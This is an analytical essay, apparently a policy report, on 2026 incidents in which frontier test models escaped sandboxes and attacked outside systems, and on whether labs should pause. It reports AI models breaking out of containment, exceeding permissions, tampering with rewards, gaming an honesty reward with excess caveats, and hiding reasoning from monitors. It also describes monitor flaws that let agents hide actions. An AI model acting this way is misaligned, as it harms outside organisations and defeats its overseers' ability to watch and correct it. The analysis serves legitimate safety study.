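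Outsiders also see less of a model's internal use than of a released product. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. As Transformer explains, the law sets no minimum standard for the reports. Developers can file them privately with an office where a single AI adviser is responsible for reviewing them. A lab that stopped releasing models but kept using them would keep its most powerful systems where the fewest people can check on them. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford concluded from the Hugging Face attack that testing models just before commercial release isn't enough, and that government needs to see what happens inside the companies, Common Dreams reported.

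Coxon, a mathematician, is the best-known advocate of the argument from training. He spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation in a post on X that drew more than 150 million views within days. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly.

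Coxon most fears an AI system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. A lab could build such a system without giving any customer access to it, so a ban on releases would not address that danger. His position is not a case against shipping today's models. He told CNN that they pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thinks the worst they can do is hack into something and perhaps badly damage infrastructure.

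Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon's post offered neither proof of wrongdoing nor anything for regulators to act on. The complaint about proof is fair, since Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The complaint about remedies is less fair, because CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not work out how either would operate.

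Coxon's testimony is better evidence of what people in the labs believe than of what they have done. His account of their beliefs has good support. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the company's staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in virtually every field. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that the more senior employees are more concerned. Coxon also had less to gain than most, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI, however.

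The main objection to stopping training is that researchers may need stronger models to make later ones safe. Nolan attributes this view to both companies and, most recently, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. If he is right, a halt would also delay the safety research that is supposed to allow training to resume. Pachocki still considers a race towards self-improving systems risky, and he favours voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development down. He and Coxon disagree partly about how much researchers can learn from existing models, which neither man can settle from the evidence so far.

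### What a delay is worth

Every version of the argument relies on premise 4, which weighs the danger against what is lost by waiting. Waiting loses some safety, because defenders can't use a model to find and fix flaws while the lab holds it back. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that defenders should have these hacking abilities too, so that they could put far more computing power into securing software than anyone else could put into attacking it (Fortune, 2026).

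A lab can sometimes deliver a model's benefits without releasing it to everyone, however. It could give the hacking abilities only to vetted defenders. Mills recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with a Claude model that the company had not released, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can study the proof without having the model. Some of Mills's sources would extend this approach by keeping the strongest models inside the labs and giving outsiders narrower products for science, mathematics or business. Delaying a general release withholds only the benefits that can't reach people in ways like these.

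A small calculation shows how the parts fit together. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose that general release would bring benefits of b = $1 billion a week, and that the lab is considering a delay of t = 6 weeks. Let p be the chance that releasing the model now leads to serious harm, L the loss if it does, and r the share of that risk which the delay removes. On average the delay saves r·p·L and costs b·t, so it pays if

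r·p·L > b·t, which is the same as p > b·t / (r·L)

A six-week delay costs $6 billion. If it halves the risk (r = 0.5) and a disaster would cost $100 billion, the delay is worth its cost when p, the probability of disaster without the delay, exceeds 6/50, or 12%. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the threshold falls to 6/250, or 2.4%. People who agree about the model's behaviour can therefore disagree about the delay because they estimate the loss differently.

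The table shows how high p must be for a six-week delay to be worthwhile, under several assumptions about who decides and what the delay achieves.

| Who decides, and what the delay achieves | Loss of $100bn | Loss of $500bn |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole; delay removes half the risk | 12% | 2.4% |
| A lab that bears a tenth of the loss and the full cost of delay; delay removes half the risk | Never pays | 24% |
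| A lab that bears a tenth of the loss and a fifth of the cost of delay; delay removes half the risk | 24% | 4.8% |
| Society as a whole; delay removes a tenth of the risk | 60% | 12% |
| Society as a whole; delay removes none of the risk | Never pays | Never pays |

The lab that bears a tenth of the loss would pay $10 billion in a $100 billion disaster. Halving the risk is therefore worth at most $5 billion to it, while the delay costs $6 billion. On these numbers, the lab would do better to release the model without the delay, even if it knew that disaster would follow. The result is less extreme if customers bear some of the cost of the delay by going without the product. The gap between the lab's share of the loss and its share of the cost of delay distorts its decision. Competition can widen this gap, because customers who go to a rival during the delay still get a model, while the lab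 loses their business.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, seems to expect a lab to bear much of the loss if its model causes damage. He said such a lab would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability, and that "we have to shut the labs down" if models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He also dismisses the current fears as a distraction, so he is not asking for a halt now.

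An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that liability can't do this job for a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. A company like Anthropic, which sought a valuation near $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public, might be able to pay for either of the losses in the table. But it would be worth far less after a disaster, and victims would still have to prove in court that its model was to blame. If the losses were much larger, other people would have to pay, because shareholders' losses are limited.

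Computing costs also put pressure on Anthropic to ship, according to the same piece. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. The part it cannot cancel averages nearly $800 million a week. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays a product, so strictly speaking the payments shouldn't affect the decision. In practice, it needs revenue to make them, and a delayed product brings in none.

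The formula is of little use for the danger that Coxon and Hubinger have in mind. If L is the end of humanity, almost any chance of reducing the risk justifies almost any delay, so the formula can't help a lab choose between six weeks and six years. Hubinger's 10% can't be used as p either, because it covers AI as a whole over a decade, whereas p is the risk from releasing one model now. Such estimates are also unreliable. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

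For disasters that are less than total, the hardest number to estimate may be r, which measures how much risk the delay removes. If the lab waits six weeks and then releases the same model with the same safeguards, r is zero and the delay is a pure loss, however dangerous the model is. Advocates of a delay therefore need to say what the lab will fix in that time and how anyone will know that the fix worked.

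The value of r also depends on what the lab holds back. Postponing a release can reduce the risk from customers' use, but it does not fix a badly built test or reduce the risk from a model that is already writing the lab's code. If staff use the model more heavily while they wait, the risk inside the lab may grow.

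## Whether better engineering is enough

The value of a delay depends on what a lab can fix during it. Many people in the industry believe a lab can fix nearly everything that went wrong in 2026. Investigators found causes for most of the incidents, and several were ordinary, such as an internet connection left open or an alert that staff dismissed. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon, also saw the problem as one of infrastructure and controls more than of models going rogue, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

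Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that labs will make the repairs without anyone forcing them. In a 15 September post covered in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he wrote that people won't use agents that ignore their intentions, so a lab that neglects alignment will lose ground to its competitors. A lab whose model does harm also faces serious legal and financial consequences. Jensen Huang made a similar case that month, calling safety an engineering issue and not a legal one, because people build AI systems and can therefore control them. That last step is weak because engineers write the training procedure, not the behaviour it produces, and Anthropic still can't name a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

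Amodei argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully a lab trains it, how well the lab can see what is happening inside it, and whether the lab will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he also thinks the careful work takes more time than the current pace allows, while Huang sees little need for a slowdown.

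Zuckerberg is right about part of the incentive. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its own actions and more likely to exceed its permissions. Altman said it would not have been good for users. Customers dislike being lied to, but they have less reason to object when an agent gets their data by breaking into someone else's portal. The test that harmed Hugging Face involved no customers. For harm to outsiders, the incentive comes mostly from liability, which is weakest for the largest disasters.

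### Keeping the model inside

Isolation is the most basic fix. By mid-August OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that agents might exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Agents now practise searching and browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

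In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run hacking tests with no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that each task has a solution. Before the test itself, it asks them to have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

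Isolation works whatever the model's motives are, even if nobody is watching. Working isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. But the lab has to know every route out, including those through other people's software, and keep them all closed. OpenAI's system keeps some outside connections because engineers need them to run and monitor experiments. When the company set teams of agents to attack its defences in September, they found flaws unknown to OpenAI. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the web, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security hole, and had not released a new version.

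Better engineering can also protect the wrong place. In April Anthropic began a company-wide security drive, moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic now says the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The earliest of the three incidents it reported in July happened that April, in a contractor's environment.

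Isolation also loses much of its value once the lab starts using the model. Employees want it to work with the company's code, internal messages and the internet, and a model with that much access is no longer in a sandbox in any useful sense.

### Watching what it does

Monitoring is meant to catch the escapes that isolation fails to prevent. OpenAI's system inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

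When Anthropic's newer monitor for evaluations detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. False alarms interrupt more legitimate work under this design, but OpenAI's August procedure could leave a misbehaving agent running for an hour. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had since built a control that halts a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command, though a person or an automatic trigger still has to give that command.

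A monitor can catch an agent that escapes through an unknown security hole, because the agent's behaviour looks wrong whatever route it takes. But the monitor must be able to see that behaviour. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the patches, according to The Straits Times.

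Sometimes a developer has a working monitor but has not switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic did not run its filters against help with biological weapons on conversations between its models and contractors. Those filters guard against misuse by people, not escape by models, but an escape monitor with a gap in its coverage would fail in the same way. In a follow-up letter from the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the July incidents. That was a fair criticism of the systems Anthropic had then. The new monitor is a response to that criticism, but evidence of how often it misses incidents would be a better one.

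### Reading its reasoning

Most frontier models write out steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading these steps lets a monitor spot a bad intention early and helps investigators tell a mistake from a knowing violation, as METR did with the Hugging Face agents.

Checking a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what is driving the model. If a grader penalises a model during training for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders never see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic has the same rule but accidentally broke it in a fraction of its training runs because of errors in code that had grown messy over time.

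GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the clearest sign that this layer is weakening. When told to keep its thinking out of its written reasoning, Astra can do so on questions where GPT-5.6 Sol struggled. Hindustan Times reports that it also does this unprompted in some tests, including tests of whether it will take destructive actions under pressure. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, found that Astra conceals its thinking most when it has been made aware of monitoring, and says he is "deeply worried by the trend".

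OpenAI says Astra still has difficulty hiding its reasoning during complex tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The summer's break-ins were long and complex, so a monitor that reads reasoning may still work on the behaviour that did the most damage. In OpenAI's experience, however, monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so its November proposal for capability limits focuses the conditions for passing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models.

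One possible substitute is a "confession". After a task, OpenAI asks the model how it did the work and rewards it separately for a truthful answer, so admitting to cheating carries no penalty. In OpenAI's tests the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even from models that had broken the rules. OpenAI reasons that telling the truth is easier for a model than inventing a plausible lie. Anthropic's experience suggests caution about rewards for honesty. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming one by adding excessive caveats to its answers, and it discarded three days of training to remove this and other bad habits. Confessions may avoid that problem, but a grader still has to recognise which confessions are truthful.

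### Training the behaviour out

Isolation and monitoring don't change the model's tendencies. A more ambitious fix is to find what causes those tendencies and stop producing them. Anthropic has the best evidence that this is possible. It suspected that models learn reckless behaviour from flawed training tasks, where cheating can earn a high score or is the only way to earn one. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable.

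The resulting model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The researchers ran the same hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none behaved as badly. So flawed tasks can cause behaviour like that seen at Hugging Face, and a lab can fix tasks. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the summer's trouble flawed tasks caused, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

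Fixing the tasks has taken a lot of work. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Even then, some flawed ones stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about them as false alarms.

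AI may speed up this work. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, acting as an automated researcher, had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures it was asked to address. If this holds up, more capable models will make repairs easier, which strengthens the case for engineering. But the experiment covered narrower failures than those in commercial models, and it relied on tests that only approximate real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious omission because the company thinks much of the reckless behaviour begins in reinforcement learning.

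Astra's safety results are mixed. On one of OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks for models that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware. But AISI found that Astra did worse in simulated hacking tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, attacking targets outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Some of that increase may reflect skill, because a stronger model can complete attacks that a weaker one would abandon, but skill also makes a lapse more harmful. Astra may behave better in everyday work and worse in hacking exercises, in which case an average score would hide the problem.

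Improvement also doesn't carry over reliably to the next model. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on deception, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's tests caught this before release. Anthropic's audits, however, gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in its own incidents. Anthropic has since added a test that combines a faulty set-up with a task that has no permitted solution, but it still describes the field as "unsettled science".

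OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring during research. OpenAI loosens the sandbox as a model moves into internal use and then to customers, so preventing harm depends more on alignment. Alignment, the engineering fix with the least settled evidence behind it, therefore matters most once the model is in wide use.

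### Writing down why it is safe

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. It differs from an ordinary checklist in that the developer must show why the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than that it has followed certain procedures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing models as well as deploying them, two years before test models began attacking outside systems.

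OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that frontier reinforcement learning runs should continue only if they have structured safety documentation. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. Managers in charge of a run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. These details come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

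A good safety case would catch faults that fall between teams. Anyone arguing that OpenAI's sandboxes were isolated would have had to account for the server so many of them connected to, and for the earlier notes that agents had left on it. But the people writing a safety case have to think of what could go wrong, which is hard when each generation of models has abilities that its makers did not expect. OpenAI gives this as its reason for calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and for doubting that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment.

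The blogger thezvi thinks the proposal would greatly improve on current practice, but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat an attempted escape as an incident even if the barrier holds. This is a good suggestion, because a lab learns as much about the model from a blocked attempt as from a successful one.

Every veto in the plan belongs to an OpenAI employee. The managers under pressure to finish a training run would also decide whether the argument for continuing it is good enough. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for Astra, until he resigned in the autumn. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that new rules will not be enough without a change in the labs' culture.

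### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's August repairs were tested within about a month. The research model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September had been trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI's search tool returned nothing useful, and the model got out through a configuration error. Diario TI reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards, but the automatic stop failed, and OpenAI cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

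Advocates of engineering can take encouragement from the comparison with July. Detection took minutes instead of 12 days, and the agent consulted a chatbot instead of taking over a company's servers. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, added two independent blocks on the route the model had used, and decided not to resume training that model. Monitoring caught the agent after isolation failed, which is the reason for having more than one layer of protection.

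Still, two safeguards failed in a single run, the isolation and the automatic stop, and the combination is worrying because the case for layers depends on their failing separately. Suppose that each of three layers misses one escape in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that one time in a hundred some common cause, such as a rushed change to shared software, disables all three at once. The combined failure rate becomes

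0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or about one in 91, eleven times worse than before. Making any single layer better would barely change it. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's two failures may have had nothing to do with each other, but a lab that multiplies its safeguards' success rates together should first have evidence that they are independent.

The trigger was also familiar. As in the spring and summer, an agent could not finish its task by the permitted route and looked for another. The incident is therefore strong evidence against any claim that the August repairs were enough. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that engineers will eventually learn to contain test models, because OpenAI could find and fix the causes of this failure too. Outsiders have reason to discount a lab's announcement of a repair until someone has tried hard to break it.

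### What a convincing record would look like

A lab could publish a target in advance, for instance a stated number of test runs with no escape, and let outsiders check whether it succeeded. The number has to be large. If each run has a probability q of ending in an escape, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn)

If a lab sees no escapes in n test runs, it can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 3/n. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs. If every run had been clean, the company could have concluded with the same confidence that escapes happen less than about once in 47,000 runs. Over ten million runs, that rate would still allow more than 200 escapes.

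The calculation also holds only if later runs resemble the sampled ones, so the sample would have to include the conditions that cause trouble, especially tasks with no permitted solution. The clean runs must also be free of undetected incidents. Anthropic's record looked clean from January until late July, while at least four incidents were in its files. Labs can miss incidents like these, which is the main reason for outside inspection. Apollo Research, one of four groups that OpenAI has let in to examine its models, plans to test whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' safeguards, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether it has already occurred in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports,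 but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Inspectors should count escape attempts as well as escapes. If a model keeps trying to get out and failing, containment is working but training is not, and the lab has little reason to trust the same model with customers' systems. If attempts become rare even when the model has an obvious opportunity, that is better evidence that the model can be trusted, provided it hasn't recognised the opportunity as a test.

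How low the rate must be depends on who bears the damage. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that labs may train models this way only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the labs' problem. Thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if it were bounded and OpenAI paid for it, but not if a failure could be catastrophic. Amodei accepts that no lab can bring the risk to zero, so Heelan's condition would probably rule out the training that Amodei wants to make safer.

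Amodei points to commercial aviation as an example of safety in a competitive industry. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash applies to thousands of later flights. A frontier lab replaces its model within months. The old model's clean record is weak evidence about a new one that can find holes its predecessor missed, so the lab has to start a new record each time. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that speed, a lab will seldom keep one model long enough to establish its safety record.

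## What labs have held back, and under which rules

Frontier labs mostly decide for themselves when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy meant to bind them in advance, and in 2026 both paused training, delayed products and kept models off the market. They wrote these policies mainly with dangerous capabilities in mind, and neither has a simple rule requiring the lab to stop when a test model escapes.

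### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to it: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these, and during development for a model that reaches "Critical", even if the company never plans to sell it.

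A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown security holes of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In AI research, a model can qualify by bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

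When a model becomes Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. If OpenAI has the specification ready, it may hardly have to halt, but even then it must sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

OpenAI faced this situation with its Astra model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It listed stricter security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but allowed other work to continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical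 and judged its safeguards good enough for release. None of these sources describes a full halt.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may give opinions but have no vote.

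The framework is much weaker on escapes. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it must review whether they are sufficient, but it doesn't have to stop anything during the review. The damage from the Hugging Face attack also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework mostly applies to models that OpenAI deploys, including important agents used only inside the company, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal research model still in training. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model.

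OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen to pause after the attack without a rule requiring it. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged this gap in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and called for an approach that goes beyond its current framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document 11 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. A separate framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, but the older framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

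OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

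Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

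Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, then, Anthropic gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

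The old policy was also becoming harder to comply with. Two weeks before rewriting it, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but the rule Anthropic dropped could soon have applied.

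Anthropic's current policy still requires delay in two situations. Both involve what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay if necessary to match their safety.

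This does not cover a close race with at least one careless rival. A lab has the most to lose by pausing in that situation, which is plausible because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if Anthropic is clearly ahead, its duty to pause ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were three months ahead and its rivals kept going, the policy could require a pause of about three months at most, even if the safety work was unfinished.

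In April, Anthropic (2026) amended its policy to make explicit that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. It revised the policy twice more by the end of May, mainly to change outside review and the threshold for biological weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve. Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must submit the report to an outside reviewer only if a model is highly capable and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can also request a review. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures,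 but not whether its decisions were good.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as a living document and announced the change openly. But outsiders most need a pledge when keeping it becomes difficult, and this one did not last until then.

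### What the labs stopped in 2026

The table shows the main cases. The durations and reasons come largely from the companies themselves.

| Lab and date | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Release: general access to its first Mythos model | Open-ended | Hacking risks | Anthropic let in more users but did not open the model to everyone |
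| OpenAI, from 20 July | Training and internal use: frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Varied; much work still paused on 18 August | Agents had compromised its research systems | Case-by-case restarts under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, July–August | Training: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | Restart after security work |
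| OpenAI, until 28 August | Training: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least 10 days | Need for tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal use and release: parts of the work on Astra | 25 days until OpenAI judged it safe to release | Possible Critical hacking abilities | OpenAI's own assessment of its safeguards |
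| Anthropic, August | Testing and training: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models' attacks on real organisations | New checks, with hacking tests offline by default |
| OpenAI, from September | Release: Astra's advanced hacking features | Open-ended | Critical hacking abilities | Planned expansion from a few testers to more defenders |
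| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use: its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's escape to the internet | Repairs and a restart on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Release: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Release cancelled | Less honest and more likely to exceed its permissions | No restart; OpenAI cancelled the launch |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Training: pretraining of its next flagship | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work | Still in force in early December |

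Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's decision not to sell Model 2 is harder to count as restraint, because the company routinely trains models it doesn't intend to release.

OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It announced the restart on 23 October.

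During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences with agents that escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort.

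### Short pauses that outsiders could hardly check

OpenAI's two pauses stopped at least some frontier training for a total of 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. That is a serious interruption for a company competing with other labs. But the August pause covered only reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while it held back its largest run. A lab can also use the time to prepare data or work on another stage, so a two-week pause may delay the next model by less than two weeks.

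Restrictions on release lasted longer. OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether and restricted Astra's hacking features with no fixed end date. But it released Astra itself less than a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. In OpenAI's own tests of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests it did not refuse help explain why OpenAI added other protections and kept the strongest features for selected users.

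Labs stopped internal use less often, and usually only in part. After Hugging Face, OpenAI cut off access to models that could run code, then fairly quickly restored limited access. The September pause went further, covering internal use of all OpenAI's most capable models. Anthropic's delay to its next flagship does not restrict internal use, and its promised 14-day wait restricts only one kind of research.

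Most of the training pauses followed an embarrassing incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time. Anthropic's November delay was closer to proactive. According to Common Dreams (2026), Amodei announced it as a way to improve the next model's security and alignment before training began, although it came after four break-ins that the company could learn from.

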